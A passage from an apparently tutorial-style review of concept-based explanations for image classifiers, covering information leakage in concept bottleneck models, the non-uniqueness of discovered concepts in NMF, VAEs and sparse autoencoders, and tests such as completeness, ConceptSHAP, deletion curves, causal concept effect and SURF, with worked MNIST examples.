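If 5s and 7s are equally common, the leakage is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The score is enough to tell the two digits apart, but the explanation refers only to something they share.

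In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) removed all 4s and 5s from MNIST. They trained one network to score the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", then trained a second to predict from those two scores whether a digit was even. Neither concept was present in any image, so the scores should have been useless, but the second network was 69% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores depend on how far each image lies from the boundary for a 4 or a 5, and that distance also gives some information about which other digit it is. The first network was trained without the even/odd labels, so leakage doesn't require training the two networks together.

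BotCL probably leaks too, despite the loss that pushes its scores towards 0 or 1. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy fell as they strengthened this loss, and suggest that the scores had been encoding extra details such as the area a concept covers. LCBM's scores are exactly 0 or 1, but its embeddings can still leak information because they determine the weight of each concept. A "curved stroke" concept could be present in both a 2 and a 3, with a weight of +2 for "even" in one image and −2 in the other. The explanation would show both weights but not why they differ.

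Learned concepts have no true labels to compare with, so researchers test them indirectly. Schrodi and colleagues replaced their discovered concepts with random ones. With random concepts, accuracy stayed fairly high when the model could use many concepts per image, but dropped quickly as they reduced that number. The discovered concepts continued to work well with fewer per image. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports strong leakage in Label-free CBM, a model that gets its concepts from a language model, and attributes it to the continuous scores.

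Rounding every score to 0 or 1 reduces the problem but usually lowers accuracy, as Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) found in *CBM-Bench* for bottlenecks trained with concept labels. It also doesn't fully solve the problem, since Mahinpei and colleagues showed that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can reveal a surprising amount about an MNIST image.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is useful because lists of concepts are rarely complete. On CUB-200 with only 22 labelled concepts, a bottleneck with very little leakage reached 47.6% accuracy, while a version with 500 extra unnamed activations reached 73.3%. The second version's predictions still improved when someone corrected the named concepts, but this required an extra training loss that penalises errors made after all the named concepts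 are corrected.

Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each class in the two models, and on average 4.3 were the same. This is good evidence that the larger model uses the named concepts sensibly. But the 26-point gain must come from information outside those concepts, so for many birds the explanation omits something that decided the answer. That may be acceptable to a user who mainly wants to correct the model, but probably shouldn't be to one who wants to know why it chose a species.

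### Built-in or post-hoc

The main advantage of a built-in concept is that the classifier uses it by construction. In BotCL, a concept with a score of 1 and a weight of 4 adds 4 to the class score. With a post-hoc method, researchers have to test whether the concepts affect the classifier.

This guarantee only covers the step from concepts to class. A deep network still computes the concept scores from the pixels. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image, even though people had defined them in advance. Concepts learned without labels have no such definition. Rudin's argument therefore applies less strongly to these models than to a short list of rules based on measured facts.

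A built-in model's concepts also explain only that model's decisions. If a hospital already uses a classifier, training BotCL on the same images produces a second classifier rather than an explanation of the first. VisCoIN and the model by Schrodi and colleagues reuse the original network's activations, which makes the two classifiers more similar but not identical. On ImageNet, the original network in the table above is wrong on 19.1% of images and the bottleneck model on 20.7%. Depending on how much these errors overlap, the two could disagree on anywhere from 1.6% to 39.8% of images.

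Schrodi and colleagues train their linear layer on the correct classes, which does not encourage it to repeat the original network's mistakes. This is sensible for a replacement, but a poor way to explain those mistakes. VisCoIN suits an audit better because it is trained to match the original classifier's output. An auditor could also compare the two models on each image and discard explanations where they disagree, although they can agree for different reasons.

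## Why there is no correct list of concepts to compare with

Researchers can't check discovered concepts against a correct list, the way they check a digit classifier's answers against labels, because several sets of concepts may fit the same classifier equally well. People also disagree about whether the right concepts are those in the images, those a person would name or those the network uses.

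### Two exact answers to one factorisation

Take a layer with two activations and two images of a 7, with activations (2, 1) and (1, 1). We can rebuild both from a top stroke, (1, 0), and a downstroke, (0, 1). In matrix form, with a semicolon between rows, the strengths and concept vectors are

U = [2 1; 1 1], W = [1 0; 0 1]

Any matrix R that has an inverse gives another exact answer, because R and R⁻¹ cancel:

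U W = (U R)(R⁻¹ W)

With R = [1 0; −1 1], the new factors are

U R = [1 1; 0 1], R⁻¹ W = [1 0; 1 1]

The concepts are now a top stroke, (1, 0), and a whole 7, (1, 1). The first image is a whole 7 plus an extra top stroke, and the second is a whole 7. Both sets of concepts reconstruct the images with zero error, so we can't use reconstruction error to choose between them.

Non-negativity rules out vectors such as (1, −1), but leaves infinitely many answers here. One vector can point anywhere between (1, 0) and (2, 1), and the other anywhere between (1, 1) and (0, 1). With two concepts, NMF has a single answer only if each concept appears alone in some image and some activation responds to that concept alone. Our example has no image with only one concept. If we added one image with only a top stroke and one with only a downstroke, NMF would have to return the two strokes.

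Answers that differ only in the order or scale of the concepts count here as "a single answer", as in *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017). For larger problems, that paper describes a looser condition that guarantees uniqueness. Roughly, both the strengths and the concept vectors must contain enough zeros in enough different places. According to *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022), they are unlikely to both meet the condition in practice. The strengths usually do, but the concept vectors often don't, for example in imaging.

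Sparsity narrows the choice further, but not necessarily to strokes. The stroke version needs four nonzero strengths, the version with a whole 7 needs three, and treating each image as its own concept needs only two. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that, without further assumptions, any reconstruction objective has the same problem as NMF with parts that always occur together.

### Why a VAE can't know which factors are the real ones

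Generative models have the same problem, and their flexible decoders make it worse. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that unsupervised learning can't recover the separate factors behind arbitrary data without built-in assumptions about both the model and the data.

A rotation shows why. Suppose stroke thickness t and slant s vary independently, and both follow the same bell curve. Now define

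a = (t + s) / √2, b = (t − s) / √2

The new factors a and b are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A decoder could convert a and b back into t and s and then draw the digit, so it would produce the same images equally often, but changing a alone would alter both thickness and slant. A VAE receives only the images, and nothing in them distinguishes t and s from a and b as the real factors. Rotating by other angles works equally well. If the factors have other distributions, we can convert each to a bell curve, rotate them, and convert back.

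Adding the classifier's output doesn't fully solve this. If we rotate two causal factors in the method of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, the images stay the same. So does the mutual information, because a and b together contain the same information as t and s. The penalties of Tran and colleagues can favor one pair of factors over the other, but they are themselves built-in assumptions.

The theorem does not rule out methods whose assumptions suit the data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the argument to concept vectors and SAEs, but that extension seems insufficiently justified. An SAE's decoder only computes weighted sums, and its concept strengths must be sparse, so it can't use most of the conversions in the proof. Those restrictions may not lead to the right concepts, however.

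Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six kinds of VAE on seven image datasets with known factors. The kind of VAE explained only 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the factors. The kind of VAE and the strength of its penalty together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Reconstruction error was little help in finding the good runs. When the researchers chose settings that had scored well on a different dataset and a different measure, the resulting model matched or beat a randomly chosen one only 55% of the time. Someone with unlabelled images would therefore have had trouble telling a good run from a bad one.

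### Three explanations of even and odd

We have just as much choice when we describe concepts in words. For example, we could explain a classifier that sorts digits into even and odd using the ten digits as concepts, answering "even" for 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. LCBM learned these concepts, and De Santis and colleagues describe them as the ones people would use.

We could also explain it with strokes. On a calculator display, the lower-left bar lights up for 0, 2, 6 and 8 but for no odd digit, and 4 is the only digit with a middle bar and no top bar, so three bars are enough to tell even digits from odd ones. Or we could start from loops. In tidy handwriting, a loop that reaches the bottom indicates a 0, 6 or 8, a flat base indicates a 2, and an open top indicates a 4.

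All three explanations give the right answer for tidy digits, so the classifier's accuracy on such digits doesn't show which one it follows. We would need to test it on unusual shapes. For example, adding a lower-left bar to a 3 makes it "even" under the stroke rule, but under the digit rule the answer depends on which digit the shape most resembles.

Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a test case where they could count the alternative sets of concepts. A model must sort six clusters of points, arranged in a hexagon, into two classes. Fifteen straight lines can divide the clusters, and each line is a possible yes-or-no concept. A model needs at least three of them, and seven combinations work. Their method samples many models, keeps the accurate ones and selects 20 that differ as much as possible. The best versions of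 the method found six of the seven combinations. An expert can then choose the one that makes the most sense.

This suits a bottleneck model. But when a classifier is already in use, the expert's preference is not evidence of what the classifier computes, and choosing the most appealing set would be the cherry-picking that Tran and colleagues warn about.

### Three meanings of "ground truth"

Researchers use "ground truth" to mean what the dataset's maker put into the images, what people see in them, or what the network computes. Suppose someone colours MNIST so that nearly every 7 is green and nearly every 1 is red, and a classifier trained on these images relies only on colour. The table compares three explanations of why the classifier gets a green 7 right.

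| Explanation | Did the maker put it in? | Would a person give this reason? | Does the classifier use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has a top stroke | No, the maker chose only the digit and the colour | Yes | No |
| It is green | Yes | No | Yes |
| It contains no red | Not as a separate property | No | Possibly |

If we used people's reasons as the standard, we would mark "top stroke" right and "green" wrong, and so prefer the method that hides the classifier's fault. The maker's records would support "green", but they couldn't show whether the classifier detects green or the absence of red. We would have to test the classifier on a blue digit to find out.

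*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that a surprising explanation may come from a bad explanation method or a bad classifier, and that we can't tell which by looking at the explanation. People can't supply the true explanation either, since nobody would need the method if they could.

The dataset maker's records can also list features that a network does not use. *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (2023) cites experiments in which networks did not necessarily use the important features that researchers had built into synthetic data. Two networks trained on the same images can also differ in how much they rely on a feature. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) used a coloured MNIST in which each digit has a typical colour, and found that a large network, ResNet-100, was more sensitive to colour than a simple convolutional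 network. It also found that TCAV tended to overestimate the effect of colour.

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) defines the true explanation as whatever influences the network's prediction, however spurious. This is the right standard for faithfulness, but even full access to a network may not yield a single answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines tiny networks, with two hidden layers of three units each, that compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Many different parts of such a network reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and each part had several valid interpretations. We can describe the function as "either, but not both" or as "one without the other". Image classifiers have far more units, so they probably allow more alternatives.

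### What happens when researchers repeat the search

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) proves that SAEs trained on different amounts of data will converge on the same dictionary if they share the same objective, there is enough data, training approaches the best solution, and there is only one best dictionary. The last two conditions can fail. Training can get stuck in a poor solution, and the 2-by-2 example has more than one best dictionary.

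Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, measured the disagreement for image encoders by training each SAE four times on the same images with different random seeds. They paired the concept vectors of two runs to make the pairs as similar as possible, then averaged:

stability = average cosine similarity of the paired vectors

The two answers in the 2-by-2 example share the top stroke, with a similarity of 1. The downstroke and the whole 7 have a similarity of 0.71, so the stability is 0.85. These are the results for DINOv2 with 2,000 concepts:

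| Method | Stability | Variation in activations explained |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with L1 penalty | 0.710 | 83.9% |
| TopK SAE | 0.542 | 89.5% |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.539 | 89.9% |
| Semi-NMF | 0.925 | 67.4% |
| Convex NMF | 0.933 | 55.5% |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.927 | 89.3% |

A stability of about 0.5 could mean that half the concepts survive a new run and half are replaced, which is how Fel and colleagues interpret it. It could also mean that every vector has turned by about 57 degrees, which would give an average of about 0.54. Evidence from language models favours replacement. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that entries tended to have either a close match in the other run or a poor one. Only 42% had a close match in a small model, and 30% in the larger Llama 3 8B.

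The archetypal SAE requires every concept vector to be a weighted average of real activations, so no vector can point in a direction unrelated to the data. Averaging over millions of activations would be impractical, so Fel and colleagues first reduce them to 32,000 cluster centres. The relaxed version in the table lets each vector deviate slightly from the average. It is nearly as stable as convex NMF and rebuilds the activations almost as well as TopK.

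Some of this stability may come from a shared starting point. In the published pseudocode, each concept vector starts as one of the cluster centres instead of a random direction. If all four runs used the same centres, they began with the same dictionary.

A test with known objects gives separate evidence that the concepts improved. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects and checked whether each object had a concept that was active only when that object was present. On DINOv2, accuracy rose from 81% with TopK to 94% with the relaxed archetypal SAE. The gain is substantial, but 81% is a weak baseline because the sets contained 9 to 20 objects. If all were equally common, a concept that was never active would score between 56% and 80%.

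### Sparse coding as a remedy

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, trace part of the instability to the encoder. An SAE estimates all its strengths in one pass, and they suspect that errors in these estimates distort the dictionary during training. To measure these errors, they trained SAEs on activations generated from a known dictionary, then kept each learned dictionary fixed and optimised the strengths. This raised the correlation with the true strengths from 0.83 to 0.98 for one small SAE, but it hardly helped when the SAE had learned a poor dictionary.

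Their method, ConSDL, therefore has no encoder. It repeats three steps:

1. Hold the dictionary fixed and find sparse strengths for each activation vector by optimisation.
2. Keep the concepts with nonzero strengths and recalculate those strengths without the sparsity penalty, which had made them too small.
3. Hold the strengths fixed and update the dictionary, with a penalty for concepts that are active together and point in similar directions.

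Across two image encoders and two language models, paired concept vectors had an average similarity of 0.84, and their strengths had a correlation of 0.78. Choi and colleagues report gains of 17.6% and 35.9% over the average of six SAE designs. The gains over the best design on each measure are only 1.9% and 13.3%, so the improvement is clearer in the strengths. The six designs didn't include the archetypal SAE, whose stability of 0.93 comes from a different setup, so the two studies don't show which remedy is more stable. ConSDL also takes more computation, and the researchers tested it only on fairly small models.

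Stability doesn't guarantee correct concepts, since a method that ignored the data and always returned the same vectors would be perfectly stable. In the synthetic tests, dictionaries that agreed more between runs were also closer to the true one, with a correlation of 0.90. But those activations were built as sparse sums of concept vectors, as ConSDL assumes, and real activations may not be. A worse dictionary can even have a higher stability score. Removing the penalty for similar concepts raised ConSDL's score on CLIP from 0.78 to 0.85, but 5,564 of its 12,288 entries were then near-duplicates.

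### Whether the disagreement matters

One view is that different sets of concepts may be equally good descriptions. Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE's dictionary as a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of the features a model "truly" uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, provide the best evidence for this reply, although it comes from language models. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that most entries reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing the unstable entries did little damage to the reconstruction, even when they removed four times as many unstable entries as stable ones. Together, the unstable entries also covered much the same region of activation space in every run. The runs had evidently produced different axes for the same region, much like using a and b in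 place of thickness and slant.

However, two sets of concepts that describe the activations equally well can lead a user to opposite conclusions about whether a concept mattered. In the 2-by-2 example, suppose the score for a 7 is three times the first activation plus the second, so the image with activations (1, 1) scores 4. If the concepts are the two strokes, the top stroke contributes 3 and the downstroke 1. If they are the top stroke and a whole 7, the top stroke contributes nothing and the whole 7 contributes 4, even though the vector for the top stroke is (1, 0) in both cases.

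Even without a single correct list, tests can reject a concept that has no effect on the classifier, so not every list is acceptable. Users can also repeat the search and give more weight to concepts that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues built new SAEs from recurring entries, and these rebuilt the activations about as well as ordinary SAEs. But Paulo and Belrose found entries with clear meanings that appeared in only one run, so keeping only recurring entries would lose some meaningful concepts.

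## Testing whether concepts account for the classifier's decisions

Researchers can test whether a list of concepts accounts for what the classifier does, even though there may be no correct list. In some tests, they try to predict the classifier's answers from the concept scores alone. In others, they delete or change a concept and measure how the output changes. A bad explanation can score well on any of these tests.

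### Completeness

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, ask how accurate a classifier would be if it had only the concept scores to work with. They find out as follows:

1. Measure how far the activations of each image patch point along each concept vector, and replace values below a threshold with zero.
2. Train a decoder, in their case a small network with 500 hidden units, to turn these scores back into activations.
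3. Run the rest of the classifier, with its weights unchanged, on the rebuilt activations and measure its accuracy.

The completeness score is

η = (accuracy from the concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the classifier − accuracy of guessing)

In the MNIST results of Wang and colleagues, accuracy was 78.1% with k-means concepts and 98.8% with the plain network. Guessing gives about 10%, so η = (78.1 − 10) / (98.8 − 10) = 0.77. This calculation only illustrates the arithmetic, because Wang and colleagues trained a new linear classifier on the concepts instead of feeding them back through the network.

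A score of 0 means the concepts are no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means they recover all of the classifier's accuracy. The classifier and the rebuilt version are both scored against the true labels, so they could be equally accurate but make different mistakes. The same is true of a bottleneck fitted to a trained network.

Completeness describes a whole set of concepts, and omitting one concept can reduce it to 0. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" when an odd number of strokes is present, and each stroke appears in half of the images, independently of the others. Someone who knows whether each stroke but one is present can only guess the answer, because it depends on the remaining stroke. The completeness of all the strokes but one is therefore 0, and adding the last stroke raises it to 1. Every stroke might fail a TCAV test here, since adding one raises the score for "yes" in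 half of the images and lowers it in the other half.

### Training concepts to be complete

Yeh and colleagues also use completeness to discover concepts. They keep the classifier fixed and adjust the concept vectors and the decoder together to maximise

log(probability of the correct class after decoding) + λ₁ · (similarity between each concept and its nearest patches) − λ₂ · (similarity between different concepts)

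The λ₁ term favours concepts that closely match a group of real patches, so that people can recognise them. The λ₂ term discourages duplicates. Completeness alone wouldn't ensure readable concepts. Yeh and colleagues prove that PCA maximises a version of the completeness score under very strict assumptions, but people in the ICE study found PCA's concepts hard to recognise.

The method was applied to a classifier with 90% accuracy on photographs of 50 kinds of animal. It started with 70 concepts, and 53 were left after near-duplicates were removed. Unlike ACE, the method finds concepts for all classes at once, so classes can share them. For example, a grass texture was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats.

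The concepts were more complete than those from ACE, k-means or PCA, and they became much less complete when Yeh and colleagues left out the completeness term. Both results are expected, because the method trains on nearly the same quantity that the test measures. The researchers also tested the method on synthetic images with known concepts, which is more independent evidence.

### Dividing the credit with ConceptSHAP

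ConceptSHAP divides a set's completeness among its concepts. It considers every order in which the concepts could join the set, and averages how much each one adds when it joins. With two concepts, the first gets

s₁ = ½ · [η(first alone) − η(none)] + ½ · [η(both) − η(second alone)]

Suppose the completeness η is 0 with no concepts, 0.5 with the top stroke alone, 0.3 with the middle stroke alone, and 0.9 with both. The top stroke's share is then ½ × 0.5 + ½ × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.55, and the middle stroke's share is ½ × 0.3 + ½ × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.35. The shares add up to 0.9, the completeness of the pair.

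This is the Shapley value from game theory. It gives interchangeable concepts equal shares and a concept that never adds anything no share. It also works well for the odd-number example with two strokes, where each stroke is worthless alone but the pair is complete, so each gets 0.5.

However, a concept's share depends on the other concepts in the set. If two near-copies of a concept have a completeness of 0.8, whether alone or together, each gets a share of 0.4. A method that splits one important concept into several will therefore make it look less important. Calculating the shares exactly also takes a lot of computation, since 53 concepts have about nine quadrillion subsets, so Yeh and colleagues estimate them by regression.

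### Removing and adding concepts in order

Deletion and insertion tests check a ranking of concepts by importance. Ghorbani and colleagues define the smallest sufficient concepts as the smallest set from which the classifier can predict the right class, and the smallest destroying concepts as the smallest set whose removal makes the prediction wrong. In practice, Ghorbani and colleagues add or remove ACE's concepts one at a time, starting with the highest TCAV score, and plot the classifier's accuracy.

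The ACE paper tested the effect of removing and adding concepts on 1,000 new images from its 100 classes, assigning each segment to the concept with the most similar examples. Removing the top five concepts caused errors on more than 80% of the images the classifier had classified correctly. Adding only the top five restored accuracy to roughly 80% of its original level. The paper also plotted results for concepts in random and reverse order. This comparison is essential because removing any five concepts may erase much of the image.

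Researchers often summarise such a curve by the area under it. Suppose three concepts contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to a class score of 1. Removing the largest first leaves a score of 0.4, then 0.1, then 0. If we give each removal a third of the horizontal axis and join the points with straight lines, the area is 0.33. Removing the smallest first leaves 0.9, then 0.6, then 0, and the area is 0.67. A smaller area is better for deletion because the most important concepts should be removed first. For insertion a larger area is better, and adding the largest first gives 0.67 here.

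The test can also be run on activations, as in *CRAFT*. For insertion, *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) starts with all activations at zero and adds concepts back. Fel and colleagues proved their result about the best order at the last layer by treating the test as a weighted matroid, a structure in which always taking the largest remaining item gives the best result. Meaningless concepts can be sorted just as well, so the best possible curve for a given set shows that the order is right, not that the concepts are good.

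Curves from different methods are harder to compare, because one method's concepts may cover more of the image than another's. Vielhaben and colleagues therefore plot accuracy against the share of pixels removed. They also warn that a method could get the steepest drop by treating the whole object as one concept, which explains no more than a saliency map. In their test, accuracy stopped falling after the first concept for PCA and for a version of MCD with orthogonal concepts.

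Deletion can also miss a concept that has a substitute. If a classifier labels an image as a 7 when it has either a top stroke or a sharp corner, erasing one of them from an image with both doesn't change the label. Insertion would show that either one is enough by itself.

Ghorbani and colleagues tested sufficiency more directly by scattering examples of a class's four most important concepts at random over a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the classifier assigned more than 80% of these images to the right class, and for more than half of the classes it got above 40% right. Guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. The classifier could behave unpredictably on images so unlike photographs, but unpredictable behaviour would rarely produce the right class so often. For these classes, the parts evidently matter more than their arrangement. This is unlikely to hold for digits, because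 scattered strokes from a 7 don't look like a 7.

### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues, in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, ask how the output changes when someone changes a concept in the image and leaves everything else alone. For a concept C that is either present (1) or absent (0), the effect on the output f is

CaCE = average of f when we set C to 1 − average of f when we set C to 0

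Without the intervention, we would compare images that happen to contain the concept with images that don't, which can be badly misleading when the concept is correlated with the class. Goyal and colleagues trained a classifier to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using images in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. Recolouring a bar didn't change the classifier's prediction, so colour had no causal effect, even though comparing predictions for red and green bars would have suggested a large one.

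If the classifier is always right and the two classes are equally common, it labels 90% of red bars and 10% of green ones "horizontal". The simple comparison therefore gives colour an effect of 0.8. TCAV gave colour a score of 1.0, the highest possible. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the correlation between colour and class inflated this score.

In the coloured MNIST experiment, the researchers controlled how much the colour of individual images varied around each digit's typical colour. With little variation, colour is nearly as informative as shape. They trained a separate digit classifier for each amount of variation, recoloured the test digits and measured the average change in the ten digit probabilities. The maximum is 0.2, reached if every recolouring moves all the probability from one digit to another.

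| Variation in colour | True effect | VAE estimate | Comparison without intervention | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.094 | 0.097 | 0.154 | 0.160 |
| 0.035 | 0.068 | 0.070 | 0.133 | 0.152 |
| 0.05 | 0.058 | 0.061 | 0.118 | 0.117 |

These classifiers used colour, but used it less as it became less reliable. The comparison without intervention overstated the effect by 64% in the first row and by about 100% in the last. The TCAV column is harder to interpret because a TCAV score is normally based on a count of images, not on changes in probability.

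Researchers can't recolour the objects in most photographs as easily, so Goyal and colleagues also tried a VAE that generates pairs of images differing only in the chosen concept. Its estimates were very accurate here, but changing the colour of a digit is an easy edit to learn. With the coloured bars, a version that started from real images instead of generating both images in each pair estimated the effect at 0.30, when the true effect was 0.58.

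They suggest two checks for cases where nobody knows the true effect. Changing the digit itself should have a large effect (the true value was 0.152), and changing a random label unrelated to the image should have almost none (they measured 0.003). Failing either check is a clear warning, but passing both doesn't prove that an estimate is right.

This VAE needs labelled concepts, whereas the total transition effect of Tran and colleagues measures something similar for switches learned without labels. Both approaches assume that one concept can change while the others stay fixed, which is impossible for mutually exclusive concepts such as an open top and a closed loop in the same place.

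Positive and negative effects can also cancel out when averaged, as they could in the method of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues. In the odd-number example, this gives every stroke a CaCE of zero. Averaging the size of each change, regardless of direction, would detect the strokes' effects.

### When random directions are complete

Completeness has a more basic problem, because meaningless concepts can reach a perfect score if there are enough of them. Take a layer with two activations, a and b, and two arbitrary directions, (1, 3) and (2, −1). Suppose the concept scores for one image are 5 and 3. Solving a + 3b = 5 and 2a − b = 3 gives a = 2 and b = 1. The two scores therefore contain all the layer's information about the image, even though neither direction means anything.

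The same is true of any layer with d activations and d random directions. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) proves that the expected squared error in reproducing a class score from k random concepts is at most proportional to 1 − k/d, so it is zero once k reaches d. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) shows that fewer than d may be enough. If a layer's 2,048 activations vary in only 50 independent ways, 50 random directions can recover them exactly. The threshold that Yeh and colleagues apply to concept scores discards some information, so their version may need more directions.

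A high completeness score therefore shows that the concept scores contain enough information to recover the classes, but not that each concept is meaningful or that the classifier uses the concepts as separate units.

A completeness score can be checked by comparing the concepts with an equal number of random ones. The random score is easy to estimate for MCD, whose version of completeness uses the classifier's weights instead of a decoder. In a space with d dimensions, k random directions cover an average share k/d of a class's weight vector. MCD's concepts reached a completeness of 0.5 with about 210 of 2,048 directions, whereas the same number of random directions would reach about 0.10. This is good evidence that MCD finds directions relevant to the class, but it doesn't show that people can understand them.

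Another remedy is to limit how many concepts can influence a class score. Srivastava and colleagues compare bottleneck models under the same limit, the "number of effective concepts". With a limit of five, their model beat the others by between 4 and 51 percentage points. Averaged over several limits, its lead was between 0.5 and 30 points.

*AnyBottle* (2026) reports the number of concepts and a measure of their consistency alongside accuracy. It also compares its selected concepts with the full SAE dictionary and with all the dictionary entries that are ever active. These comparisons help separate the benefit of choosing good concepts from the effect of having fewer.

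Schmalwasser and colleagues test the concept vectors directly. If the vectors come from one set of images and are applied to another, they train a classifier to tell the two sets apart. The easier this is, the less they trust the vectors on the second set. If a vision-language model supplied the concept labels, they look for systematic mistakes, such as always marking "sky" and "clouds" together, because these change what the vector stands for, whereas random mistakes tend to cancel out. Both checks require named concepts, so they could help with discovered concepts only after someone has named them.

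### Complete but useless

A set of concepts can be small, complete and easy to understand, yet useless as an explanation. For a digit classifier, the ten concepts "is a 0" to "is a 9" meet all three conditions, but saying that an image is a 7 because it "is a 7" only repeats the prediction.

No test in this section would reject concepts that restate the class, such as "is a 7". Removing "is a 7" ruins the prediction, and changing it has a large causal effect. Completeness may favour such concepts, since a method trained for completeness can learn to detect the classes. Whether a concept is informative depends on what the user already knows. If the classifier separates even from odd digits, "is a 7" is a reasonable explanation for the label "odd".

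### When the decoder does the work

A decoder can also make an explanation look better than it is. The score for the odd-number example is 1 only if the decoder can work out whether a number of strokes is odd, which a weighted sum can't do. A person who sees the list of strokes has to find that rule without the decoder's help. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, therefore argue that the calculation from concepts to output should be as simple as possible. Their measure, SURF, uses a weighted sum:

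score for a class = Σ (importance of concept for the class) × (strength of concept in the image)

They add the classifier's own offset and compare the result with the real output for every class. One of their error measures is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Suppose the classifier gives 86% to a 7, 12% to a 1 and 2% to the rest, while the explanation gives 60%, 38% and 2%. The error is (0.26 + 0.26 + 0) / 2 = 0.26, even though both predict a 7.

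To test the measures themselves, Kumar and Ahuja constructed explanations of known quality. The perfect explanation has one concept per class, the classifier's own weight vector for that class. They then randomised the importance scores, and finally the concepts as well. The table shows how often the top class calculated from each explanation matched the top class given by the classifier, which distinguishes 101 kinds of object.

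| Explanation | Trained decoder, as in Yeh and colleagues | Reconstruction, as in ICE | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 9.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Random importance scores | 9.0% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Random concepts and importance scores | 97.6% | 3.3% | 1.3% |

With the trained decoder, the random explanation scored far higher than the perfect one. This is not quite a fair test of completeness, because the decoder received one concept score at a time, whereas Yeh and colleagues give it all the scores together. A decoder with the right weights could also have reproduced the classifier exactly, so the 9.0% reflects a failure of training. Still, the result shows that a trained decoder's score can depend heavily on how the training went.

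Randomising the importance scores did not change the result of ICE's reconstruction test, which ignores them. In SURF, it barely reduced agreement on the top class but raised the probability error from 0 to 0.86, which is why Kumar and Ahuja compare all the classes. The perfect explanation in this test uses concepts that only restate the class, such as "is a 7". SURF therefore measures only faithfulness, and they recommend reporting it with a test of interpretability.

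They then applied SURF to seven discovery methods with five concepts per class. These are the results for six of them on the same classifier:

| Method | Same top class | Probability error |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.20 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.38 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.43 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.63 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.88 |
| Yeh and colleagues | 6.3% | 0.88 |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful, which seems too strong for some of them. SURF uses importance scores as weights, but CRAFT's Sobol indices measure variance and ConceptSHAP values are shares of completeness, so neither should add up to a class score. For ICE, Kumar and Ahuja used TCAV scores instead of the exact concept weights that ICE can also provide. The comparison is fairer to MCD and HU-MCD, whose importance scores are weights. Still, many users will read an importance score as a weight,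 and the low results show how much that can mislead them.

Several methods find concepts using only images of one class, so they do badly on SURF, which tests whether the concepts can also reproduce the classifier's scores for all the other classes. This weakness matters to someone who wants to know why the classifier chose 7 rather than 1, but less to someone who only wants to know which parts of the image supported the 7. SURF also works only at the last layer, where the classifier's only remaining computation is a weighted sum.

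### When deletion creates an unnatural image

Deletion tests need no decoder, but they can produce unnatural images. If we cover a tyre with a grey disc, the prediction may stay the same because the tyre's outline remains, or change because the classifier was never trained on cars with grey discs. Deleting a concept from the activations carries the same risk.

Vielhaben and colleagues reduce the problem by filling each hole from the surrounding pixels. They avoid the insertion test because it would require filling in most of the image. However, filling can undo the deletion. If someone cuts a gap in the stem of a 7, a good filling algorithm will probably close the gap, and the missing piece will wrongly appear not to matter. HU-MCD instead excludes the hidden region from the network's calculations.

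Kumar and Ahuja consider deletion tests too unreliable to use. The scattered-concept images suggest that this goes too far, but different tests can rank the same methods differently. HU-MCD's creators found it more faithful than MCD when they masked concepts in order of importance. SURF also ranked HU-MCD higher when both methods had only a few concepts per class, but ranked MCD higher as the number grew.

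## Testing on images whose concepts are known

Researchers can test a method on images whose concepts they know, either by building the images from parts they choose or by using images that people have annotated. They then check whether the method finds those concepts. If a network classifies the images perfectly and the method misses a part that decides the class, the method is probably at fault.

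### Five shapes that decide and ten that don't

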